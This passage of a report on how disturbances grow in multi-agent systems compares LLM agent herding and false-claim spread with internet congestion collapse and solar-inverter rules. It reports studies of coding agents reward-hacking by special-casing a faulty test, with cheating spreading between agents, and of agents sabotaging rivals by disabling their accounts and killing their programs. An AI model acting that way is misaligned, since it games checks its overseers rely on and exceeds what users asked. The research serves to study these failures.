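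Researchers tested four models on 11 word pairs. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The table shows how size affected groups of GPT-4o agents, which had no initial preference between "White" and "African".

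| Agents in the group | Share of agreements on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few early matches quickly fill everyone's memory and decide the outcome. In a large group, these chance effects cancel out, leaving a slight bias in how the model responds to its memories, which acts at every meeting. Testing one agent with an empty memory misses this bias. As with the cars, a sufficiently thorough test of a single agent would reveal the problem, in this case by recording its response to every possible memory.

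Larger groups were therefore more predictable, whereas agent bullwhip makes identical supply chains differ more and more. The outcome became certain at group sizes ranging from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests a group of 20 could miss a bias that appears in every group of 20,000.

None of these outcomes is an error, because the agents earned points for agreeing and there was no correct word. Flint and colleagues say that their measure of bias does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values.

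### Songs that become hits by chance

The Music Lab experiment of 2006 placed people in separate online "worlds" with the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In some worlds, people could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in those worlds than in the worlds without download counts.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs, presented only as titles and lyrics. Each agent had an assigned age, country and taste in music. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing anyone else's choices. In 16 other worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many times earlier agents had recommended each song. Half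 of these worlds also ranked the songs by popularity.

Every song's count began at zero and the experimenters planted no favourite, so any early lead came from the agents themselves. This makes the experiment a better test of amplification than one that starts with a large majority. Two random halves of a group recommended almost the same songs when agents saw no counts, but different worlds running the same model produced different hits when counts were shown. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the ranked worlds predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

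To measure how far a world had moved from independent judgement, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all songs of (share in this world × ln(share in this world / share without counts))

A song whose share rises from 2% to 20% adds 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, to the divergence. The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in the original experiment when songs appeared in random order, and about four times when songs were ranked. The ratio fell because ranking increased people's divergence by a larger factor than the models'.

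People also corrected themselves more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change in the ranked worlds was close to zero. The models might still have recovered in a longer experiment.

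GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did in the ranked worlds, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. Models that scored higher on a broad test of ability generally herded less. In the opinion study, however, larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family. This may be because the song agents had lyrics to judge, while the opinion agents had only the majority's view to guide them.

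The comparison with people is approximate, because people listened to songs and downloaded them for their own use, whereas agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Limiting agents to four titles also strengthens the herding, because a song that nobody picks cannot recover. When agents could pick 12, they herded less, although the main pattern remained.

### Committees that drift apart

Small differences can also grow when agents exchange arguments. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five agents that discuss a policy question with three options for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent states how strongly it favours each option, and the average is the committee's position. Over many runs, the researchers measure:

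D(t) = the average distance between two runs' positions after round t

They then plot the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20 and take the slope, λ. If λ is positive, the runs are moving apart, and D(t) grows by an average factor of e^λ per round.

Their strictest test removed all randomness from the software, so that identical questions led to identical discussions. They then reworded or reformatted each question in 19 ways without changing its facts or options. The committees' positions still moved apart in nearly all of the 12 scenarios, and the final decision often changed. When the agents answered once, without discussion, the wording still affected the decision, but often less, especially in the most fragile scenarios.

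In a second test, commercial models received the same question repeatedly at the least random setting, where answers still vary slightly. The table gives λ for one scenario and the growth it implies.

| Committee | λ | Growth per round | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 2.2% | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 5.6% | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.095 | 9.9% | 5.0 times |
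| Several models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 5.3% | 2.4 times |

Some of this growth may come from accumulated randomness rather than amplification. If each round only added new random differences to the old ones, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and λ would come out at about 0.05. Only the mixed committee without roles has a λ clearly above that. Shimao and colleagues also consider the repeated runs weaker evidence of growth than the test without randomness, where no new chance differences can enter.

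Shortening the agents' memory of earlier arguments from 15 to 3 reduced λ in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it. This suggests that repeatedly reusing old arguments is one way differences grow.

Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the committees are mathematically chaotic or that all such committees are unstable. They also leave open whether instability makes decisions worse. Two committees may both have reasonable grounds for different recommendations on a difficult policy question.

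### False claims that spread

An error is easier to judge when the claim is plainly false. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (*From Spark to Fire*, 2026) tracked single false claims, such as the wrong version of a software package, through groups of agents that build on one another's work. They counted an agent as having adopted a claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it.

In their model, q is the chance that a message containing the claim persuades its reader in one round, and d is the chance that an agent drops the claim. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the claim, then:

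next sᵢ = (1 − d)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − product over i's sources of (1 − q × the source's s)]

The product is the chance that none of the agent's sources persuades it. Suppose six agents all read one another, one starts with the claim, q is 0.37 and d is 0.025. The model predicts that, on average, 47% of the group will hold the claim after one round and 80% after two.

While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if:

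qρ > d

Here ρ describes how densely the network connects agents. It equals 5 if each agent reads five others. In a one-way chain, where no message returns, ρ is zero. The test predicts no growth in such a chain because it detects feedback loops, but a false claim can still travel from one end to the other.

Xie and colleagues planted claims in groups with four kinds of network and fitted q and d to the results.

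| Network | q | d | Final share of agents with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages pass through a hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layers of agents | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers, with contact inside each layer | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| No centre | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Agents hardly ever dropped a false claim, so d was close to zero. At that value, almost any network containing a loop meets the condition for growth, so the criterion does little to distinguish safe networks from dangerous ones. The model closely matched most of the observed curves, but a model with two adjustable parameters can fit many curves that rise and level off.

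In these experiments, more agents come to hold a claim, but the claim itself doesn't necessarily become more wrong. The researchers supplied the claim, so the results show how it spreads once it has appeared, but not how often such claims appear.

The proposed defence is software that sits between the agents and records which earlier message each claim came from. It can intervene when a claim starts to spread, without changing who communicates with whom. In at least 89% of runs, it kept the false claim from prevailing at the end.

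False claims spread much less readily in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), which tested six agents on 1,317 quiz questions over five rounds. The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology for how many new cases each case causes, was 1.08, barely enough for false claims to keep spreading. It reached 1.21 in networks where a few agents have most of the connections.

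Jamshidi's defence checks claims against outside evidence, gives unreliable agents less influence and isolates the least reliable ones. It lowered the reproduction number to 0.81 and the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Outside checks would reduce errors even if agents never copied one another, so slower spread may not explain the whole improvement. The two studies measure spread differently, but together they suggest that a planted claim that agents need for their work can spread much further than an ordinary wrong answer to a quiz question.

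### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also copy behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating included writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

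When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of copying. Team agents also read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and this sentence by itself led 44% of single agents to cheat. A fairer comparison varies only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

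| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

This result is relevant even though an agent that breaks an explicit rule is no longer well-behaved, because most of these agents obeyed the rule when they worked alone under the original instructions. They would therefore have passed a test of single agents.

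Vaid considers whether agents may copy an accepted cheat because acceptance acts as permission or because the cheat shows them a method that works. The evidence supports both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so approval matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

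Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether cheating spreads further. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. Where these honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

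The planted cheater can't have caused all of this directly. It had only six neighbours, and 11% of the 191 agents free to choose is about 21. Many of the others must have started on their own or copied someone who had, so cheating spread from several starting points at once. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests why agents started on their own. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

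Warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds. They were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record carried no label.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Honest work was also bound to fail in all the tasks, which is unusual.

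Agents have also copied one another in this way outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an attack in which agents used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board. There is no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can behave worse than a single agent even if no error spreads. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

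Agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14, or half of the cases at best. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 or more. Agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

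The main explanation is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for safety problems. When they did notice one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Each coder did its own part as instructed, which is usually what people want from an agent.

No disturbance grows here, and reducing the gain between agents would not help. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably close the gap either. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file.

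This task is artificial too, because its designers chose goals that can't all be met at once. A team that misses cases to save money is still pursuing one of its assigned goals. Srinivasan and colleagues call the result unsafe because they judge it against the single agent's choice.

### Identical choices and escalating conflicts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several smaller experiments that show different kinds of failure. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these facts favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

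The agents share a wrong answer here, with little sign of amplification. Their common evidence favors that answer from the start, and their discussion doesn't bring out the information that would correct it.

Other experiments found that agents synchronised. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". The coincidence is harmless, but it comes from the similarity of the models, as do the correlated trading errors of AI investors. Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more, because they will run on different models and have different information.

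A conflict between agents came closer to a feedback loop. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disguised their own code, disabled their rivals' accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

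Each agent was still trying to complete its task, but sabotage went well beyond what its user had asked for. The instructions made some conflict inevitable, but they do not explain why the agents' methods became so much more aggressive over time. Anthropic recorded how the conflicts ended but not how much stronger each response was than the last, so the experiment does not give a value for the gain.

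Agents also overloaded a shared computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent may have asked more often because the others were crowding it out, which would be amplification, or all of them may have chosen the same aggressive approach from the start. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the model and on users' instructions.

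## Internet congestion and solar inverters, two collective failures that were repaired

The AI agents that sent 2.4 million requests to a busy computer system repeated a problem from the early internet. In October 1986, computers that kept resending data brought parts of the network almost to a standstill. In 2011, German engineers warned that hundreds of thousands of solar power systems could all switch off at once. Engineers fixed both problems by changing the rule each device followed.

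A device counts as well-behaved here if it follows its technical rules and does the job its owner wants, such as delivering a file or protecting equipment.

### The congestion collapse of October 1986

Computers on the internet send data in packets. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the receiving computer acknowledges the packets that reach it. If no acknowledgement comes back within a set time, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. Without this rule, files would arrive with pieces missing.

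*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes a connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, whose speed fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. At that speed, a page of 2,000 characters would have taken almost seven minutes to send instead of half a second.

The main fault was in the timer that determined when a sender would resend an unacknowledged packet. The TCP specification suggested waiting about twice the average round-trip time, which is the time for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return. On a busy network, packets wait in queues, so round-trip times become longer and much more variable. At 75% of capacity, they can vary by a factor of 16. According to Jacobson, the suggested timer could cope with loads of at most 30%. Above that, senders began to resend packets that were only late, and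 the copies lengthened the queues and delayed more packets.

He describes the load on the network with a feedback loop:

load now = N + γ × load one interval earlier

N is the normal load from new traffic. Leftover packets, and the resending they cause, add γ units of load for each unit of load in the previous interval. If γ is above 1, the queues grow exponentially until they overflow.

Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels found that Berkeley's version of TCP was misbehaving and could be tuned to cope better. But the timer formula came from the specification, so a programmer who followed it would have contributed to the collapse.

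### How senders learned to slow down

Jacobson and Karels gave each sender a congestion window, a limit on how many packets it may have in transit at once. They also changed the timer so that a sender waits the average round-trip time plus twice its typical deviation before resending a packet. If the average and the deviation are both 400 milliseconds, the sender waits 1,200 milliseconds instead of 800.

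A new connection begins with a window of one packet, and each acknowledgement raises the window by one, so it doubles every round trip. This is called slow start because it is slower than the earlier practice of sending a whole window of packets at once. After a timeout, the sender records half its current window as a safe level and returns to one packet. It doubles the window every round trip until it reaches the safe level, then adds only about one packet per round trip.

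Suppose a sender has a window of 16 packets when it loses one, and each round trip takes a tenth of a second.

| Round trip after the timeout | Window in packets | Packets per second |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 16 | 160 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 |
| 5 | 9 | 90 |
| 8 | 12 | 120 |
| 12 | 16 | 160 |

If the network is at least as crowded as before, the sender will probably lose another packet at about this point and start again. If other senders have left, it can keep going and use the capacity they freed.

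The sender also waits longer after each failure. If the resent packet gets no acknowledgement either, the sender might wait one second, then two, then four and then eight, a pattern called exponential backoff.

Senders cut their rates proportionally because queues on a congested network grow exponentially, and senders have to slow down at least as fast. They raise their rates by small amounts because an overfilled network takes a long time to clear. Jacobson says that raising rates by a constant percentage would make the network oscillate wildly, but he omits the derivation as tedious.

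He tested the rules with four file transfers that started three seconds apart and shared a link that could carry about 25 kilobytes per second.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | about 11,000 | 8,281 |
| Packets resent | about 4,000 | 89 |
| Speeds of the four transfers (kilobytes per second) | 8, 5, 5, 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5, 4.5 |
| Capacity wasted (kilobytes per second) | about 6 | almost none |

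Jacobson chose conditions that would provoke congestion and reports one run of each kind, but the difference is large. The old senders also harmed themselves, because together they would have used the link's full capacity if they had resent only the packets that were actually lost.

The new rules' effect on the internet as a whole is harder to measure, because there was no internet without them to compare it with. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* partly credits them for the internet's success, because the collapses of 1986 showed where the internet was heading without them. Later versions of TCP, beginning with TCP Vegas in 1994, also treat growing delay as a sign of congestion, so they can slow down before packets are lost.

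### A rule that is stable for any layout

Jacobson's rules worked in practice long before anyone could explain their dynamics well. In a later mathematical analysis, *Dynamics of TCP/RED and a Scalable Control*, Low, Paganini and colleagues (2002) found that TCP, combined with a common way of managing queues, can become unstable as delays lengthen or links become faster.

Paganini, Doyle and Low (2001), in *Scalable Laws for Stable Network Congestion Control*, designed a rule without this weakness. Each link calculates a congestion price, which rises while traffic exceeds the link's target capacity and falls while traffic is below it:

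rate of change of price = (traffic − target capacity) / target capacity

Each sender learns the total price along its route and lowers its rate when the price rises. The difficulty is that the news is always old. For one sender on one link, the deviation from the steady rate follows this equation:

rate of change of deviation = −(α/τ) × deviation τ seconds earlier

Here τ is the round-trip time and α is the strength of the response. The deviation dies out if α is below π/2 (about 1.57), however long the round trip takes. Without the division by τ, a sender that is stable on a short route could be unstable on a long one. For example, a sender that always corrects at a rate of 10 per second is stable only if the round trip takes less than 0.157 seconds. With α = 1, the scaled rule corrects at 10 per second when the round trip takes 0.1 seconds and at 5 per second when it takes 0.2.

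If 100 senders each responded as strongly as a sender alone on the link should, their combined response would be 100 times too large. Senders have no count of how many others share the link, so the rule makes each sender's response proportional to its own current rate. The rates on a full link add up to its capacity, so the responses add up to one full correction however many senders share the link. A sender whose route crosses several congested links also divides its response by the number of those links.

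The proof must account for senders with different delays. On a single link, the combined response to a wave of any frequency is an average of the senders' responses, weighted by their shares of the traffic. The theorem shows that no such average can reach the point where the feedback loop would sustain its own oscillations. The same result holds for networks of any layout.

*Congestion control for high performance, stability and fairness in general networks* (Paganini, Wang and colleagues, 2003) states the assumptions more fully. The result is local, so it covers small departures from the steady state and not a collapse like that of 1986. It assumes that traffic behaves like a fluid instead of separate packets, that routes stay fixed, and that all senders follow the rule and stay connected long enough to respond. Senders must also know their round-trip times and an upper limit on the number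 of congested links they cross. Each link's target rate is slightly below its real capacity, so no queues add to the delay in the steady state. *Global Stability of Internet Congestion Controllers with Heterogeneous Delays* (Ying, Dullerud and Srikant) later gave conditions under which a network also recovers from large disturbances.

This is consistent with the proof that cars using only relative measurements cannot guarantee string stability. The cars in that proof measure differences from their neighbours, so they can't detect a disturbance that affects them all equally. A network link measures total traffic against a fixed capacity, so if every sender speeds up by 1%, the link's congestion signal rises and reaches all of them. Each sender can also measure its own rate, as a car with a speedometer can measure its own speed.

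The physics is also easier, because excess traffic accumulates only once, in the price, whereas a car's command accumulates twice before it becomes a position. Paganini and colleagues note that their proof would fail if the loop contained a second accumulation.

The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than string stability. It guarantees that every network returns to its steady state, but not that the largest deviation along the way stays below one limit for all networks. On a single link whose senders have equal delays, the total traffic follows the same equation for any number of senders, so adding senders does not make the deviation worse. For long routes through many congested links, the theorem does not establish how large the temporary deviations can get.

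### Retries that arrive together

Exponential backoff makes senders retry less often, but it does not stop them from retrying at the same time. Suppose 10,000 programs lose contact with a service at the same moment. If they all retry after one second, then after two more and then after four more, the service receives 10,000 requests at once each time. If each program instead waits a random time of up to ten seconds, the service receives about 1,000 requests per second.

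During an outage in June 2025, Google Cloud's systems overloaded the infrastructure they depended on as they restarted, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Google called this a "herd effect" and said the software lacked suitable randomised exponential backoff. Recovery took another two hours and 40 minutes, while engineers slowed the restart and sent traffic elsewhere.

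Amazon Web Services had a similar failure that October, described in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). A software defect made an important database unreachable for over two and a half hours. One system that relied on it manages the physical servers on which customers rent computing power. That system must renew a temporary lease on each server every few minutes, and many leases expired during the outage.

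The database came back at 2:25 a.m., and the management system tried to renew the leases. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The original fault was gone, but the queue kept the system from recovering. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

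A second loop formed later that morning. Automatic health checks failed on working machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. The checks repeatedly removed these machines from service and restored them. This overloaded the checking system and caused more removals, until engineers switched off part of the automation. AWS has said it will limit how much capacity such checks can remove and will adjust how much new work it accepts to the length of the queue, much as TCP senders adjust to congestion.

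### Solar inverters and the 50.2 hertz rule

The voltage in Europe's power grid alternates 50 times a second, a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency rises when power stations generate more than customers use and falls when they generate too little. An inverter, which converts a solar panel's output for the grid, can measure this frequency directly.

German rules used to require small generators on the local grid to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This seems sensible, because a high frequency means there is too much power. When solar panels were rare, losing them all made little difference. By 2011 there were so many that a serious fault elsewhere could have pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz and removed a large part of Germany's solar output at once. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from FNN, a German body that writes technical rules for power networks, warned of this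 risk.

In *Grid-related ancillary services*, the German economics ministry (BMWi) compares the capacity at risk to that of 9 to 13 large power stations. The European grid's reserve could replace only about 3 gigawatts. Losing much more would have turned a surplus into a shortage and could have caused blackouts. FNN describes this as a danger rather than something that had happened, so engineers fixed the problem before the failure occurred.

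New systems had followed a better rule since April 2011, but existing ones needed new settings. FNN recommended that some inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, and that others still switch off completely, but at different frequencies depending on their type.

Suppose inverters are producing 9 gigawatts and their shutoff thresholds are spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 hertz. If the frequency reaches 50.3 hertz, a tenth of the inverters have switched off, and the grid has lost 0.9 gigawatts instead of 9. The grid would lose the same amount if every inverter reduced its output by a tenth. Because the grid responds to total output, inverters that switch off abruptly at different frequencies can have the same combined effect as inverters that reduce their output gradually. Kohli's simulated investors benefited from varied selling rules for the same reason.

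Inverters also have to reconnect without causing a new surplus. Those with gradual control would wait until the frequency had fallen to 50.05 hertz, and some would then wait another 60 seconds. The others would reconnect at their individual thresholds after 30 seconds.

The plan covered about 315,000 solar systems with a combined capacity of about 9 gigawatts. Each had started operating after 1 September 2005 and had a capacity of more than 10 kilowatts, which left out small rooftop systems on family homes. Most needed a visit from a technician. FNN expected the work to take three years, at up to 11,000 systems a month, and to cost €65 million to €175 million, or about €200 to €560 per system, excluding some administrative costs.

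A 2012 government ordinance required grid operators to carry out and pay for the retrofits, and owners to cooperate. The operators' *System Stability Regulation* page listed the types of inverter that needed changing. The work ran late because it involved so many owners, installers, manufacturers and network operators. By August 2014 Germany had converted 200,000 systems, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* reports that all the older systems above 10 kilowatts have since been retrofitted.

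The study of solar inverters also drew attention to other small generators, which NS Energy reports were set to disconnect at 49.5 hertz. This rule removes power when the grid is already short of it, so even a gradual version would make the disturbance worse. Disconnecting at 50.2 hertz, by contrast, counters a surplus, although it can remove far too much power.

### What made the repairs possible

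In both cases, the dangerous behaviour came from an explicit rule in every device. Engineers could read the rule, calculate what would happen if every device followed it, and write a better one. They did not have to coordinate the devices afterwards, because each could act on a signal it already received. Senders could detect congestion from lost packets without any change to the network's equipment, and every inverter could measure the grid's frequency.

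Both repairs also required someone who could change the devices. Jacobson and Karels could put their rules into Berkeley's version of Unix, an operating system that many internet computers used. Users had a selfish reason to install it, because in a test with a single connection, the old software used only 35% of the available capacity, and slow start more than doubled the connection's speed. Owners of solar systems gained nothing directly from new settings, which helps to explain why Germany needed a law and asked grid operators to pay.

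The fix for internet congestion still depends partly on voluntary cooperation. A sender that resends only lost packets but does not slow down could take capacity from senders that do slow down. Jacobson wrote that senders could prevent overload by themselves but could not guarantee fair shares. He proposed that network equipment drop more packets from computers that used too much capacity.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

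Data centres have recently had the same problem as the inverters, but on the demand side. They protect their computers by switching to batteries and generators when the grid's voltage looks abnormal. On 22 July 2026 a power line in northern Virginia failed, and the grid's protection isolated it correctly. Data centres in the area disconnected anyway, according to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States.

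One group of data centres first dropped 2,970 megawatts of demand. This raised the voltage, and PJM says a second group dropped another 1,099 megawatts in response. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two. It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, more than twice the size of those in July 2024 and February 2025.

The second loss was about 37% as large as the first, so if high voltage caused it, the gain around this loop was well below 1. But the cause is less certain than PJM's account suggests. The timeline in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that attempts to reconnect the broken line at both ends failed within the 15 seconds before the second loss. Some of the data centres may have responded to those attempts rather than to high voltage. These findings are preliminary. Equipment and operators brought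 the voltage down, the frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz against a normal 60, and the data centres returned within 30 minutes.

Most of the loss in 2024 came from repeatedly reconnecting the broken line, which caused six short faults in 82 seconds. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) reports that about 1.26 of the 1.5 gigawatts disconnected at the third fault. Many data centres counted voltage dips, typically disconnecting after three within a minute and staying off until someone reconnected them by hand. Shalin Savalia, who wrote the article and designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues that "no individual setting was wrong", but that companies had copied the same designs from site to site, which made the sites disconnect together.

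The rule is again explicit, and every site can measure its voltage, but changing the sites is harder. Savalia says some need only new settings, others need redesigns that would take years, and some existing equipment can't stay connected through such dips.

In July 2026, Texas regulators approved rules that require data centres to stay connected through specified disturbances, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*. National rules are further behind. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, sent proposals to the federal regulator in November, and PJM submitted its own, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. But NERC's first set of standards was not due to include minimum requirements for staying connected. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

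## What the cases share, where they differ and which remedies fit

In some cases, disturbances grew as they passed along a line of cars or a supply chain, or around a loop of traders, booksellers or computers. In others, many agents created a large disturbance by acting at the same moment. The table compares the main cases. Its growth figures are in different units, so they cannot be used to rank the cases by severity.

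| Case | Route | What a well-behaved agent does | Measured growth | Evidence | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Chain | Holds its gap and settles behind a steady leader | A slowdown of 6 mph became more than 25 mph after seven cars | Road test | Longer gaps, radio links, one car driving steadily |
| Beer Game with people | Chain | Orders sensibly, given what she can see | 4 extra cases a week became 28 at the factory | Laboratory games | Seeing everyone's stock |
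| Supply chains run by language models | Chain | Follows the rules and tries to keep costs low | The supplier's orders varied 13 to 130 times as much as demand | Simulation | Spending caps, training on all four firms |
| Amazon booksellers | Loop | Prices as its owner intended | 27% per round | Observed prices | A person reset one price |
| Flash Crash | Loop, then chain between markets | Follows its own strategy and market rules | Futures fell about 5% in minutes, some shares almost 100% | Records of one event | Probably a five-second pause |
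| AI investors | Synchronisation | Follows a prudent risk limit | Falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with older automated advisers | Simulation with fixed rules | Different limits for different clients |
| Coding agents that copy cheats | Loop | Obeys the rules when alone | One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% | Experiment | Early warnings from honest agents |
| Internet in 1986 | Loop | Resends packets that seem lost | Speed fell from 32,000 to 40 bits per second | Real failure and later tests | Slower sending after a loss |
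| Solar inverters | Synchronisation | Disconnects at 50.2 hertz, as the rules require | About 9 gigawatts could have switched off together | Calculation before any failure | Gradual or spread-out thresholds |

### Which conditions matter

Five conditions recur across the cases, though hardly any case has all five. An agent or a whole loop amplifies disturbances at some frequencies (a gain above 1), responses are delayed, agents see only their neighbours, they follow identical rules, and there are many of them.

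The booksellers had only the first of these. There were two of them, they used different rules, and each could see the other's price. The loop's gain of 1.268 was enough to cause the price spiral, and delay affected only its speed.

The inverters, by contrast, were dangerous because hundreds of thousands of them shared a threshold. Each one responded to the frequency of the whole grid, so a limited view was not the problem, and the danger did not depend on one inverter amplifying another's response.

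Delay made the cruise controllers worse, but the estimated gain for the cars in the platoon is above 1 even without it. When a verifier corrects other agents' errors, delay alone can cause instability. The proof about long lines of cars depends on limited sight, but Beer Game players still amplified orders when they could see everyone's stock.

Adding agents always makes things worse in a chain with a gain above 1. The evidence conflicts on whether the same is true of agents that copy one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* tested three models in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the pull of the majority stayed the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own leanings weakened. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found conformity of 55–65% in groups of 10 to 40, with no trend. But its agents were instructed to share their thoughts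 "while fitting in", which may have affected conformity more than group size did.

In earlier experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and García, agents stopped reaching consensus above a certain group size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to how models read a long list of opinions. They recognise a strong majority but can miss a slim one. If that is right, software that showed agents the totals instead of a list might let much larger groups reach consensus.

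### Two tests for connected agents

Control engineers have general tests for whether systems that are stable alone will stay stable when connected. One is the small-gain theorem. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) states that a feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the total gain around the loop is below 1, taking each system's gain as the largest it has for any disturbance.

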